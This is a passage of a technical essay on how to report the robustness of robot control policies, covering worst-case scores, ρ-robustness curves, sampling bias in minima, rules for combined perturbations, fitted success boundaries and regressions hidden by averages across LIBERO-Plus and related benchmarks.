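In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) reasoned that a change in friction or mass affects a robot much as an extra force would. Their method, RARL, alternates between training a policy that controls the robot and one that earns reward by making it fail, for example by pushing on the foot of a one-legged hopper.

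Pinto and colleagues trained policies at standard mass and friction, then tested them with a different torso mass, different friction, and finally both. The adversarially trained policies received more reward than ordinary ones at most combinations. The results were published as curves and heat maps, so readers could see where each policy weakened. Pinto and colleagues trained for the worst case, but they didn't reduce the test results to a single minimum.

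Later benchmarks broadened the range of disturbances. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) offers more than 60 tasks in which an evaluator can disturb what the policy observes, the action it sends or the environment. The disturbance can be random noise, a deliberate attack, a change to the robot's body or a change in its surroundings. In one test, a language model received the task, the robot's state and its reward, and gave the policy false readings, which hurt its performance more than random noise did. An attack like this can uncover failures that a grid of masses would miss, but a stronger attack might find worse ones.

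Gu and colleagues, however, usually report performance in the original or deployment environment and mention the worst case as one alternative. So even within robust reinforcement learning, researchers have not settled on worst-case reporting.

### What a ρ-robustness curve adds

A single minimum doesn't reveal how far conditions must move from normal before the policy fails. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz-Regularized Critics Lead to Policy Robustness Against Transition Dynamics Uncertainty*, a different team from HumoSlope's, address this with a measure called ρ-robustness. They put the nominal condition at the centre of a grid of masses and friction values. The distance ρ is the number of grid steps from the centre, counted along whichever parameter has moved further. For each distance, they take the lowest average reward:

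R(ρ) = min J(i, j) over all cells with max(|i|, |j|) = ρ

where i and j are the steps in mass and friction. The overall minimum is the lowest point on this curve.

The tests on a simulated four-legged Unitree Go2 covered every combination of seven friction scales, from 0.4 to 2.5 times normal, and seven changes in torso mass, from −4.5 to +4.5 kg. Each of the 49 combinations had 25 trials. The table gives results for a bounding gait with PPO, a standard training method, and with two versions of the paper's own method. The versions differ in λ, the strength of a penalty that keeps the policy's estimates of future reward from changing sharply between similar states.

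| Policy | ρ = 0 | ρ = 1 | ρ = 2 | ρ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 11.3 | 11.2 | 10.5 | 9.0 |
| Their method, λ = 0.01 | 13.5 | 12.4 | 10.8 | 9.1 |
| Their method, λ = 0.001 | 14.2 | 13.6 | 11.6 | 3.1 |

The version with λ = 0.001 has an overall minimum of 3.1, far below PPO's 9.0, but the curve shows that it leads until the last step. It is the better choice for an operator whose robot stays within 3 kg of its normal mass, on floors with 0.6 to 2 times the normal friction, though not for anyone who might go beyond those limits. Chen and colleagues call λ = 0.001 the best setting for bounding, which is fair only up to ρ = 2.

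The curve still doesn't show the direction of the failure. There are 24 cells at ρ = 3, and the policy may have collapsed with a heavy load, on a slippery floor, or with 4.5 kg removed from the torso, which few operators would do. A label naming the worst cell would help. The distance also treats 1.5 kg as equivalent to one step in friction, which comes from the grid and has no physical basis.

### The minimum depends on the edge of the grid

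A floor with a friction coefficient of 0.01 lets a robot accelerate at only about 0.1 m/s², by the formula in the previous section. Practically no walking policy could work there. If the grid includes such a floor, every policy has a worst-case success rate near zero, and the score can't be used to compare them. Pinto and colleagues recognised the same problem in training, where an unreasonably strong adversary can always stop the robot.

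Less extreme choices of test range matter as well. The M2TD3 team tested ordinary TD3 policies, trained at a friction of 1.0, on the one-legged hopper. Over frictions from 0.1 to 2.0, the average reward was 2,970 and the minimum 2,840. Over frictions from 0.1 to 3.0, the average was a fifth lower, at 2,390, and the minimum 86% lower, at 400. Both were lower because the wider range included floors with more grip than the same policies could handle.

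The choice of range can also change which training method looks best. With the narrower range, domain randomisation had a better worst-case score (3,420) than M2TD3 (2,880). With policies retrained for the wider range, M2TD3 scored 621 and domain randomisation 528, a difference well within the error.

Readers can't infer the range from a benchmark's name, either. "HalfCheetah 1" varies friction from 0.1 to 4.0 in the M2TD3 paper and from 0.1 to 3.0 in RRLS. The standard value is 0.4, so both ranges include floors with more than seven times the normal friction.

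### Noise pulls the minimum down

Suppose a policy's true success rate is 80% in each of eight conditions. If an evaluator runs 20 trials per condition, some results will by chance be above 80% and others below, and the lowest will average about 67%. With 500 trials per condition, the lowest will average about 77.5%, which is still too low.

For K equally hard conditions with a true success rate p and n trials each, the expected minimum is roughly

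p − c√(p(1 − p)/n)

where c grows with K. It is about 1.4 for eight conditions, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000. Adding conditions therefore lowers the score even when the new ones are no harder than the old. The same effect tilts a ρ-robustness curve downward, because the number of cells rises from 1 at the centre to 8, 16 and 24 at the next three distances. It is unlikely to explain a fall as large as the one from 11.6 to 3.1.

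The bias is largest for policies that are equally good everywhere, which are the ones a worst-case score should favor. The policy above, which succeeds 80% of the time in every condition, can be compared with one that succeeds 70% of the time in one condition and 95% in the other seven. The second policy's true worst case is 10 points lower. But with 20 trials per condition, its expected minimum is about 70%, because the seven strong conditions rarely produce the lowest result. On average, the evaluator would rank it above the first policy.

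*Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) found this instability in language models when comparing prompts by their accuracy on the worst-scoring group of examples. The apparent worst group remained the worst in fewer than half of the resamples on a dataset of online comments with eight identity groups, but in about nine out of ten on two other datasets. The stability of a minimum therefore has to be checked for each test. Reporting the gap between conditions doesn't avoid the problem, since *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) shows that sampling noise also inflates several common measures of how much performance varies between groups.

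### Policies with the same minimum

In the Go2 results, PPO and the version with λ = 0.01 have almost the same minimum, 9.0 and 9.1. But under nominal conditions, where the robot may spend most of its time, the λ = 0.01 version scores 13.5 and PPO scores 11.3. An operator who saw only the minimum would miss this difference.

Two policies with similar minima can also have different weaknesses. On LIBERO-Plus, GR00T-N1.7 does worst with new starting poses and Xiaomi-Robotics-0 with new camera positions, though their lowest family rates are only 2 points apart.

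A minimum can even hide a regression. Suppose an update raises a policy's success rate on slippery floors from 60% to 62% but lowers it in dim light from 90% to 70%. The worst-case score rises by 2 points despite the 20-point loss in dim light. The score falls only if the success rate in some condition drops below the previous minimum, so it doesn't alert the operator to losses that stay above that level.

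### Making a worst-case claim more reliable

Defenders of worst-case reporting can answer the objection about range by basing the range on the robot's intended use. An operator can measure the slipperiest floor and the heaviest load on site and give both to the evaluator before testing starts. The guarantee then covers only conditions within those limits. Conditions outside the range are still worth testing, but their results belong in separate rows so that an impossible floor doesn't determine the headline score.

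Averaging the lowest few conditions reduces the influence of a single unlucky result. Pinto and colleagues used a version of this idea to define their training objective, the conditional value at risk:

CVaR = E[J | J ≤ Q_α]

An evaluator can also average the returns at or below the α-quantile Q_α, for example the lowest tenth. RoboGauge similarly averages the lowest half of a robot's scores for each motion goal. In the example with eight conditions at 80% and 20 trials each, the mean of the lowest three would be about 72%. This is closer to the true 80% than the expected lowest score of about 67%, but still too low.

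Smoothing the minimum by averaging over too many conditions brings it back close to a plain average. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* found that smoothed versions of the minimum replicated better because they ranked prompts almost as the plain mean did. It also matters whether the tail consists of conditions or trials. *A Schema Bounded Language Model for Refining Robot Policies* (2026) reports the worst tenth of completion costs across trials, so the figure captures unusually slow runs rather than difficult conditions.

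Re-testing deals with the bias more directly. The evaluator runs a first round to find the apparent worst condition, then runs new trials there and reports only those. Any bad luck that made the condition look worst doesn't affect the new trials, so in the example the second result would average 80%. With 20 trials in each of eight conditions and 100 new ones in the lowest-scoring condition, this takes 260 trials, compared with 4,000 if every condition gets 500.

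The first round may pick the wrong condition as the worst, and the re-test result will then tend to be higher than the true minimum. Re-testing the lowest two or three conditions and publishing each result reduces that risk. Re-testing can't find a failure that lies between the tested settings, which is one reason some evaluators fit a map of success over the whole range of settings.

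## Mapping success when several factors change together

Suppose a robot always gets up a dry 15° ramp and always crosses a flat floor with a friction coefficient of 0.2. A table with one row per family of conditions would show two perfect results. But the robot needs a coefficient of about 0.27 just to stand still on a 15° ramp, so it will slide every time if the ramp is as slippery as that floor. Reporting the worst single condition wouldn't reveal this either, because the robot succeeds in each condition separately.

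Some evaluators therefore treat success as a function of several parameters at once and look for the boundary where it falls below a set level. Real floors, slopes, loads and lights vary continuously and change together, so a map like this better reflects the conditions a robot works in, but it takes far more trials than a table that lists each condition separately. The extra trials are more useful when an operator could not have predicted the combined results well from the separate ones.

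### Four predictions for the same pair

Here s₀₀ is the nominal success rate, s₁₀ is the rate with only factor A changed, s₀₁ is the rate with only factor B changed, and s₁₁ is the rate with both changed. If s₀₀ is 0.95 and each factor alone lowers success to 0.70, at least four predictions for s₁₁ are defensible.

| Rule | Prediction | A measured rate of 0.48 is |
|---|---|---|
| Harder factor alone: the lower of s₁₀ and s₀₁ | 0.70 | worse than predicted |
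| Product: s₁₀s₀₁/s₀₀ | 0.516 | worse than predicted |
| Sum of losses: s₁₀ + s₀₁ − s₀₀ | 0.45 | better than predicted |
| Sum of shifts in log-odds | 0.22 | better than predicted |

The product rule is right if factor B ruins the same share of otherwise successful trials whether or not factor A has changed. Losses add if the two factors never ruin the same trial. The success rate is the same as under the harder factor alone if the milder one ruins only trials that would have failed anyway. Logistic regression, a common way to fit success rates, uses the log-odds scale, log(s/(1 − s)). A report of a harmful "interaction" means little to readers unless the evaluator names the rule it was measured against.

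Fei and colleagues use the product rule, though their formula makes this hard to see. They pool the successes from all four settings and work out each setting's share, so that p₁₁ = s₁₁/(s₀₀ + s₁₀ + s₀₁ + s₁₁) and so on. Their gap measure is the covariance of the two factors among the successes:

Δ = p₁₁ − (p₁₀ + p₁₁)(p₀₁ + p₁₁)

Because the four shares add up to 1, this simplifies to

Δ = p₁₁p₀₀ − p₁₀p₀₁ = (s₁₁s₀₀ − s₁₀s₀₁)/(s₀₀ + s₁₀ + s₀₁ + s₁₁)²

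The denominator is always positive, so Δ has the same sign as s₁₁s₀₀ − s₁₀s₀₁ and is negative whenever the joint rate s₁₁ falls below s₁₀s₀₁/s₀₀. In the example, 0.48 × 0.95 − 0.70 × 0.70 is −0.034 and Δ is about −0.004. By this measure the interaction is negative, even though the policy did 3 points better than the sum of losses predicts.

### OpenVLA-OFT under fifteen pairs of perturbations

Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT under six of the LIBERO-Plus families, one at a time and in all fifteen pairs, with 2,000 trials per setting. They left out reworded instructions because the policy largely ignores its instructions. The table compares five of the pairs with three of the rules, using the nominal rate of 97.1% from their first round of tests. That rate also reproduces the test statistics they published for the pairs.

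| Pair | Harder factor alone | Product | Sum of losses | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background and image noise | 71.5% | 63.1% | 60.2% | 51.1% |
| Background and camera position | 57.3% | 50.6% | 46.0% | 37.7% |
| Lighting and object layout | 71.8% | 60.7% | 56.8% | 57.2% |
| Object layout and starting pose | 39.1% | 28.9% | 13.8% | 24.4% |
| Camera position and starting pose | 39.1% | 23.1% | below zero | 19.1% |

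All fifteen measured rates are 3 to 13 percentage points below the product rule's prediction. Twelve of these gaps are significant at the 5% level in Fei and colleagues' test. Their test leaves out the failures, which makes it too conservative when success rates are high. The other three gaps are also significant at that level in a test that includes the failures.

They conclude that generalisation is "intrinsically non-decomposable", which is a stronger claim than their results support. Success was higher than the sum of losses predicts for eight of the fifteen pairs, and higher than the log-odds rule predicts for all fifteen. An operator who multiplied the separate rates would overestimate success for every pair, by 6.6 points on average. Those estimates are a poor basis for a safety claim, but a reasonable way to choose which pairs to test first.

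Still, the shortfall against the product rule is stronger evidence than it looks, because mixing easy and hard tasks normally raises the joint rate above the product. Suppose half the tasks always succeed and the other half succeed 50% of the time under either factor. Each factor alone then gives an average success rate of 75%, and multiplying the two averages gives 56%. But if the factors act independently within each task, the joint rate is 62.5%. LIBERO's tasks differ in difficulty, yet the joint rate was below the product for every pair of factors.

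For two pairs of changes, the policy failed more often than the separate failure rates can account for, whichever rule is used to combine them. A new background alone made OpenVLA-OFT fail in 14.25% of trials, and image noise alone in 28.5%. Even if those failures never overlapped, they would add up to 42.75%. With both changes, 48.95% of trials failed, so in at least 6% of trials the policy could cope with either change alone but not with both. The same calculation for background and camera position gives about 5%. Readers can't detect these failures from a separate result for each family.

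### Why Factor World gave a different answer

In 2023, Xie and colleagues concluded nearly the opposite, that engineers can study the factors one at a time. They tested all 21 pairs of seven factors in Factor World and compared the success rate under each pair with the rate under the harder of its two factors alone. In 16 pairs, the two rates differed by no more than 6%. Two of the other five pairs, new distractors with either new lighting or new object textures, were easier than the harder factor alone.

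Part of the disagreement remains when the same rule is applied to both studies. By Xie and colleagues' measure, the fifteen LIBERO-Plus pairs fall 18% to 51% below the harder factor. Training may explain much of the difference. The Factor World policies learned from demonstrations in many environments, each with a different value of every factor. OpenVLA-OFT learned from LIBERO's standard scenes, so every perturbation was new to it. Nobody has tested this explanation by running the same pairs on both kinds of policy.

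The physical trials can't distinguish the product rule from the sum of losses. Xie and colleagues' robot succeeded in 52.8% of trials with new table textures, 55.6% with new textures and backgrounds, and 50.0% with new textures and distractors. For textures and distractors, the product rule predicts 46% and the sum of losses predicts 42%. If each rate comes from 36 trials, as the rate for textures alone does, its standard error is about 8 points, so both predictions are consistent with the result. The background pair is even less informative, because new backgrounds alone lowered success by less than 3 points.

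The evidence again suggests that losses compound when more than two factors change. *VLA-GAUGE* (2026) found that the overall loss grew as combinations went from one category of perturbation to three, and that the ranking of the models changed with the combination. One combined test therefore can't replace the others. This limits the "All" condition in *Colosseum V2* (Morgan et al., 2026), which applies every perturbation at once. A policy that does badly there might be very sensitive to one perturbation or mildly sensitive to many. The causes of failure are easier to separate in RoboStress's bundled scenarios, which combine only two or three faults.

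### Where the camera and the objects can be

The simplest maps cover one or two parameters. Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026), in *RoboLab*, ask which camera and object positions go with success. They worked with two simple table-top tasks in simulation, putting a banana, or a banana and a cube, in a bowl. In some trials they shifted the wrist camera or the external camera at random, and in others they scattered the objects by 10, 20 or 30 cm. They then trained a neural network to estimate how the positions θ are distributed among successful trials. By Bayes' rule, this distribution is

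p(θ | success) = P(success | θ) p(θ)/P(success)

Yang and colleagues reweight the results so that the prior p(θ) is the same at every position. The curve is then proportional to the success rate at each position. It shows relative success rates but not absolute ones, so a policy that succeeds 90% of the time at its best position can have the same curve as one that succeeds only 9% of the time at its best position.

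Each curve shows success relative to that policy's own average, so converting it to actual success rates requires the policy's overall success rate. With the wrist camera shifted, π0.5 succeeded in 60% of trials, π0-FAST in 25% and π0 in 10%. If all three curves were at 1.5 times their average height at the camera's normal position, the success rates there would be 90%, 38% and 15%, but the curves alone would make the three policies look equally good. Yang and colleagues publish the overall rates in a separate table, so readers can do this conversion.

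The curves suggest that moving the wrist camera away from its normal position reduces success much more than moving the external camera. Success peaked when objects were a little over 0.5 m from the robot's base, probably because of the arm's reach. The wrist-camera result is the less reliable of the two. The success rates move in steps of 5 percentage points, which suggests 20 trials per camera. At that sample size, a 10% success rate is two successes, too few for any method to draw a reliable curve for π0. The measure of camera displacement also adds metres to radians, so a shift of 10 cm counts the same as a turn of 5.7°, and a technician can't use the scale to find out how far a camera mount may twist.

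### Pushes from every direction

*LocoWM* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a map that is easier to use. The robot, a Unitree Go2-W with four legs and wheels for feet, carries an unsecured load on a flat platform on its back. Its controller predicts the robot's tilt and acceleration over the next tenth of a second and corrects its commands before the load starts to slide.

In simulation, the robot drove forward at 0.5 m/s while Zhao and colleagues pushed its body from different directions with different forces. They counted the trials in which the load stayed on and plotted the results on a circular chart. The angle shows the direction of the push, the distance from the centre shows its force, and the colour shows the success rate. A contour marks where the load stays on in half the trials.

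The new controller kept the load on more often than the three alternatives at every force tested, averaged over directions. The map also shows that all four controllers cope with harder pushes from the side than from the front or back, and that the new controller's contour is the outermost in nearly every direction. For a robot that works in a corridor, where people bump into it from behind, success in the weak directions matters more than the average.

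However, both parameters describe the same push. Zhao and colleagues tested slopes and bumps separately, so the map can't show whether a push that is harmless on flat ground would tip the load off on a ramp. In their demonstrations, the physical robot recovered from a backward and a leftward push with a bottle on the platform. This shows that the behaviour carries over to hardware, but not which pushes would make the physical robot fail.

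### The cost of a complete map

The number of settings grows as quickly for a map as for a worst-case grid. LIBERO-RIG's eleven families form 55 pairs, each with 25 combinations of its five severity levels, for a total of 1,375 settings. At 500 trials per setting, one policy would need 687,500 trials, more than three-quarters of the number Cui and colleagues ran for all nine of their policies. Combinations of three families add another 20,625 settings. Combining all eleven would take 5¹¹ settings, or about 49 million trials at one trial per setting.

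Fei and colleagues limited the experiment to 30,000 trials for fifteen pairs by using one pooled setting for each pair. A pooled setting is enough to find out which families interact, but it does not locate a boundary. To locate one, an evaluator has to spread the trials over the parameters' ranges and fit a surface to the results.

Space-filling designs spread the trials evenly. The usual choice, Latin hypercube sampling, divides each parameter's range into as many slices as there are trials and places the trials so that each slice contains exactly one. With 10,000 trials and eight parameters, a regular grid could test only about three values of each parameter, whereas a Latin hypercube tests 10,000. Each trial also provides evidence about all eight parameters.

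Good coverage of each parameter doesn't guarantee good coverage of their combinations. Kim used this method in ROBOGATE, with friction coefficients from 0.05 to 1.2 and object masses from 0.05 to 2 kg, both spaced logarithmically. In 10,000 trials, only about 170 would combine a friction coefficient below 0.1 with a mass above 1.5 kg. About 17 of those would also have an object in the smallest tenth of the size range.

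Boundary-focused sampling concentrates later trials where the outcome is uncertain, because trials where the policy almost always succeeds or almost always fails add little information about where the boundary lies. To choose the second round of trials, Kim divided each continuous parameter's range into ten bins and kept those where 30% to 70% of first-round trials had succeeded. The second round drew only from the ranges these bins covered, with 30% of its trials in a region of low friction and heavier objects where the success rate seemed to change fastest.

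This method can miss part of the boundary between success and failure because it judges each parameter separately. If 75% of high-friction trials succeed but heavy objects usually still fall, the evaluator would drop the high-friction bin as safe, even though the boundary for heavy objects runs through it. Spreading some second-round trials over the full parameter ranges protects against this.

### A boundary across friction and mass

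Because Kim, who works at a company called AgentAI, tested a scripted controller on a simulated arm, the results illustrate the method and say nothing about learned policies. From the 20,000 trials in both rounds, Kim fitted the success rate s to the friction coefficient μ and the object's mass m in kilograms:

log(s/(1 − s)) = −1.469 + 3.691μ − 0.419m − 1.400μm

At a success rate of 50% the left side is zero, which gives the friction needed for each mass:

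μ*(m) = (1.469 + 0.419m)/(3.691 − 1.400m)

| Object's mass | Friction needed for 50% success | Friction needed for 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 kg | 0.43 | 1.04 |
| 0.5 kg | 0.56 | beyond the tested range |
| 1.0 kg | 0.82 | beyond the tested range |
| 1.5 kg | beyond the tested range | beyond the tested range |

The fitted surface is more useful than a separate limit for each factor. Kim also estimated the mass at which success crosses 50% when friction is ignored, and got 0.42 kg with a 95% interval from 0.10 to 0.75 kg. The interval is probably so wide because the limit depends on friction. On the fitted surface, the mass the arm can handle half the time rises from 0.34 kg at a friction coefficient of 0.5 to 0.96 kg at 0.8. An operator who knows the friction coefficient can use the fitted surface to find the right mass limit.

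The choice of success level matters at least as much as the curve. Kim suggests keeping friction above 0.49 as an operating limit, but half the trials fail at that value, and few factories would accept a robot that drops or misses half the parts. According to the fitted surface, 90% success requires objects lighter than about 0.36 kg, even at the highest friction tested.

Kim also misreads the interaction. The term −1.400μm is negative, and Kim takes a similar negative term in a larger model to mean that low friction and high mass together are worse than their separate effects predict. On the model's log-odds scale, a negative term means only that extra friction helps a heavy object less than a light one, which makes the combination less harmful than the separate effects predict. The fitted equation gives 88% success for a 0.1 kg object at a friction of 1.0. Lowering only the friction to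 0.1 gives 24%, and raising only the mass to 1 kg gives 60%. Adding the two shifts in log-odds predicts 6% for both changes together, but the equation gives 16%. The product rule also predicts 16%, so by Fei and colleagues' standard there is hardly any interaction here.

### What a fitted surface can get wrong

A fitted surface can only take the shapes its equation allows. In Kim's equation, more friction always raises the predicted success rate for an object of a given mass, at least up to 2.6 kg. If success actually peaked at moderate friction and fell on both sides, as it did with object distance in RoboLab, an equation of this form would not show the peak. Kim acknowledges that the model misses more complex effects, and chose it because operators can read a formula.

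The equation soon stops making sense outside the tested range. Above about 1.4 kg it requires more friction than any trial had, and at 3 kg it gives a negative friction coefficient. Simple errors can also mislead readers within the range. Kim writes that a 1 kg object needs a friction coefficient of 0.62, but the published equation gives 0.82. The fitted success rate at 0.62 is 39%, so an engineer who relied on Kim's stated value would overestimate how often the arm succeeds.

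Parameters that are missing from the map can shift the boundary too. Kim's trials also varied the object's size, shape, balance and placement, the number of obstacles and the error in the arm's joint positions. A map of friction and mass averages over these in whatever mix the sampling produced. The second round used narrower ranges for several of them and always included at least one obstacle, so the mix in the combined data wasn't chosen to match any workplace. Mass and size also varied independently, whereas larger objects in a real parts bin tend to be heavier. With the individual trial records, an operator can reweight the results to match the objects on site.

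A good fit score doesn't rule out these errors. Kim reports that a fuller risk model reached an AUC of 0.780 with both rounds of data, up from 0.754 with the first round alone. AUC is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen failure as riskier than a randomly chosen success. A model can rank trials correctly and still put the 90% line in the wrong place. The comparison is also weaker evidence for boundary-focused sampling than it seems, because the two-round model had twice as many trials. Kim also lists a comparison with equal numbers of trials, but its figure for uniform sampling is the same 0.754 from the smaller data set, and its figure for sampling only near the boundary is an estimate.

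A better check is to pick ten points along the predicted 90% line, run 100 new trials at each and see whether about 90 succeed. This takes 1,000 trials, a twentieth of the number Kim ran to make the map. If the arm succeeds 95 times at one end of the line and 60 at the other, the equation has the wrong shape and the operator should not rely on the line.

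## Whether averages hide regressions in published results

The hypothetical policy update in the first section lost 18 points on friction while its mean rose by one point. Real examples are harder to find because most published tables compare policies from different developers. These tables can show that a policy performs poorly with new camera positions, but not that an earlier version performed better. To detect a regression, an evaluator must compare two versions of a policy under the same conditions and find a drop too large to attribute to chance.

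LIBERO-Plus comes close to this, because Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT alongside three close variants. OpenVLA-OFT consists of four policies, one for each LIBERO suite. The first variant, the joint version, is a single policy trained on all four suites. The second, RIPT-VLA, starts from OpenVLA-OFT and adds reinforcement learning. Fei and colleagues trained the third themselves, starting from published OpenVLA-OFT weights and using more than 20,000 successful demonstrations in perturbed scenes.

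| Condition | OpenVLA-OFT | Joint version | RIPT-VLA | Trained on perturbed scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 97.1% | +0.5 | +0.4 | not reported |
| Camera position | 56.4% | −0.8 | −1.2 | +36.4* |
| Starting pose | 31.9% | −10.2* | −0.7 | −1.6 |
| Wording of the instruction | 79.5% | +1.5 | −1.9 | +6.3* |
| Lighting | 88.7% | +4.0* | −0.3 | +6.2* |
| Background | 93.3% | −2.3 | −1.7 | +0.6 |
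| Image noise | 75.8% | +2.8 | −2.3 | +13.5* |
| Object layout | 74.2% | −5.5* | 0.0 | +3.4 |
| Total | 69.6% | −1.7* | −1.2 | +9.9* |

The last three columns give changes from OpenVLA-OFT in percentage points. An asterisk marks a change in a perturbation family or in the total that is significant at the 5% level, corrected for testing seven families at once. The test treats every variant as an independent trial.

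### One policy in place of four

The joint version's total fell by 1.7 points, which shows a slight decline but hides a 10.2-point drop in success from new starting poses. That drop amounts to almost a third of OpenVLA-OFT's successes in that family, and about 158 of the roughly 170 successes lost overall. The joint version's nominal rate, the figure most developers advertise, rose by half a point.

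The average hides the regression more completely for an operator whose arm always starts in the same pose. In the published data, the joint version's success with changed object layouts is 5.5 points lower than OpenVLA-OFT's, but gains in lighting, image noise and wording cancel the loss. The plain mean across the six families other than starting pose is therefore almost the same, at 78.0% for OpenVLA-OFT and 77.9% for the joint version. Leaving out the starting pose isn't unusual, since two earlier robustness benchmarks, The Colosseum and VLATest, don't vary it either.

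An earlier round of tests supports the main pattern. The joint version did 6.6 points worse than OpenVLA-OFT with new starting poses, 3.9 points worse with new layouts and 5.8 points better with new lighting. The two rounds aren't independent, because Fei and colleagues built the final benchmark by filtering the variants they had already tried. With new backgrounds, the joint version was 8.8 points worse in the first round but only 2.3 points worse in the final benchmark, so the size of a regression can depend heavily on which variants represent the family.

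These results don't establish that training on all four suites together generally makes a policy worse at new starting poses, which would take several training runs of each kind to show. But an operator deciding whether to install this particular joint version doesn't need to know the cause, because the results were measured on the two sets of weights available.

### Reinforcement learning and a small, even decline

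RIPT-VLA's nominal success rate is 0.4 percentage points higher than OpenVLA-OFT's, or eight more successes in the standard 2,000 trials. Under perturbation, its success rate is lower than OpenVLA-OFT's in six of the seven perturbation families and equal in the other. These results could easily be presented as reinforcement learning raising nominal success at the expense of robustness.

The differences are too small to support that claim. The largest, a 2.3-point drop with image noise, is about one and a half times its standard error, and the fall in the total could also be due to chance. The nominal gain is no more certain. Results fell in all six families, which is mild evidence of a real decline, since this would happen only about 1.6% of the time if rises and falls were equally likely and the families were independent.

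Comparing the two policies' outcomes on each of the same 10,030 variants could settle the question. Two closely related policies probably agree on most variants, and comparing them only where they disagree would detect a smaller difference than comparing their separate success rates.

If the decline is real, the total summarizes it well. No family fell far more than the others, so a developer who saw the total fall by 1.2 points would have roughly the right idea about each family, though the nominal score would mislead them.

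### A ten-point gain that stopped at the starting pose

Training on perturbed scenes raised the total to 79.5%, the highest of the eleven policies. More than half of the 9.9-point gain came from tests with changed camera positions. Fei and colleagues trained the policy on camera angles that differed from the test angles by 5°, so its 92.8% success rate in those tests was measured at viewpoints close to ones it had trained on.

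Fei and colleagues didn't vary the starting pose in the training data, and whether success with new starting poses rose or fell depends on the baseline. They compare their policy with the joint version, which gives a gain of 8.6 points. Compared with the original OpenVLA-OFT, success fell by 1.6 points, which is within the range of chance. The joint version may be the fairer baseline for judging the training method, since both policies cover all four suites. An operator who already runs OpenVLA-OFT needs the comparison with the original, which shows no improvement.

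The policy with the best total is also far from the best on new starting poses. It succeeded from 30.3% of them, while UniVLA succeeded from 46.2% despite a total of only 42.9%. NORA, another small open VLA, and the version of OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera also did better, at 37.0% and 38.7%. This isn't a regression, because the policy was never good at new starting poses. But a developer who took the ten-point gain as evidence of general robustness would wrongly expect the policy to have improved on them too.

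Cui and colleagues tested the same policy, under the name OFT-Plus, on LIBERO-RIG's hardware faults. Its mean success rate over the eleven fault families was 79.6%, compared with 76.1% for OpenVLA-OFT. OFT-Plus did better by 19.7 points when they moved the scene camera, by 16.6 when they turned it and by 4.8 when they changed its field of view. On each of the other eight families, the two policies differed by less than 2 points, and OFT-Plus was 0.2 points worse on average. The three scene-camera families therefore account for the whole 3.5-point gain in the mean, and an operator whose scene camera is bolted to the wall would gain almost nothing from the update.

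### Updates that improve every condition

An average does little harm when success rates move in the same direction under every condition. *F4R* (Yu, Wang et al., 2026) describes an update method that seems to produce this pattern. When a physical robot arm fails, an AI model diagnoses the earliest mistake from the video. The system then rebuilds the scene in a simulator, varies it around the conditions that caused the failure, and trains the policy there. The starting policy was π0.5, and each success rate below comes from 20 physical trials.

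| Task | Original conditions, before | Original conditions, after | Failure conditions, before | Failure conditions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick fruits | 70% | 100% | 40% | 100% |
| Place cup on coaster | 60% | 95% | 35% | 95% |
| Stack bowls | 50% | 85% | 30% | 80% |
| Place block in drawer | 70% | 95% | 0% | 85% |
| Mean | 62.5% | 93.75% | 26.25% | 90% |

All eight rates rose by at least 25 points. Yu and colleagues also split the fruit-picking task by what had changed in the scene. Success rose from 40% to 100% with new object layouts, from 65% to 100% with new backgrounds, from 55% to 90% with new lighting, and from 25% to 70% with distracting objects. A developer deciding whether to install the update would make the same choice from the mean as from the separate rates. An operator with a cluttered table would still want to see the rate for distracting objects, because 30% of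 those trials failed even after the update.

The training method may explain why nothing got worse. Yu and colleagues kept training on the original physical demonstrations alongside the simulated ones so that the policy wouldn't forget what it had learned. Without the original data, success under the original conditions was 85% instead of 93.75%. The difference is seven trials in 80, so it is only suggestive. Even 85% is much better than the starting policy's 62.5%, so any forgetting made the gain smaller but didn't cause a regression.

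Results like these can't show how often updates cause regressions. Developers are more likely to publish an update that worked than one they abandoned, and they usually test the conditions the update was meant to improve. LIBERO-Plus contains one well-supported case of masking among three relatives of a single policy, which shows that masking happens but is too little evidence to estimate how often.

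### Unrelated policies with nearly the same average

Averages hide much larger differences when the policies have little in common. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues, 2026) introduces w²VLA, a small VLA that receives the target object's location and the skill to perform as separate inputs. The paper reports a LIBERO-Plus total of 69.7% for w²VLA, almost the same as OpenVLA-OFT's 69.6%. But w²VLA succeeded in only 9.8% of trials with new camera positions, compared with 56.4% for OpenVLA-OFT, and in 59.9% of trials with new starting poses, compared with 31.9%.

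The totals are not quite comparable. The 69.7% matches a plain mean of w²VLA's seven families, while LIBERO-Plus's usual weights would give 68.0%. Tsagkas and colleagues also gave their policy the objects' true locations from the simulator, whereas OpenVLA-OFT had to find the objects itself. They did this because some simulated objects look nothing like their names. The cream cheese, for instance, is a plain blue box.

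w²VLA fails with new camera positions because it receives the target's location as a position in the image and learns which hand movement goes with each position. When the camera moves, the same image position corresponds to a different place on the table, so the hand goes to the wrong spot. Tsagkas and colleagues call the result catastrophic and suggest expressing locations in three dimensions relative to the robot. They would not have arrived at this remedy by looking only at w²VLA's average drop of 18.8 points from its nominal rate.

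X-VLA's results on LIBERO-RIG are similarly uneven. It ranks sixth of the eight policies by its mean of 71.0%, but first when Cui and colleagues miscalibrated the camera relative to the arm, made movements too strong or too weak, or moved the robot's base. Its mean is low mainly because it succeeded in only about 30% of trials with a moved scene camera and 33% with a turned one. An operator with a fixed camera could leave out the three scene-camera families, which raises X-VLA's mean to 81.6% and its rank to second, behind π0.5 at 84.6%.

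### Nominal rank and robust rank

A nominal success rate is an even weaker guide to robustness than an average over perturbations. Wang and colleagues measured both for six policies. The robust average in the table excludes wording and covers the other six LIBERO-Plus perturbation families.

| Policy | Nominal | Robust average | Lowest family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 98.1% | 73.9% | Camera position, 40.2% |
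| UnifoLM-VLA-0 | 97.9% | 78.8% | Camera position, 57.0% |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 97.9% | 75.1% | Starting pose, 38.4% |
| Cosmos Policy | 97.6% | 80.5% | Starting pose, 52.6% |
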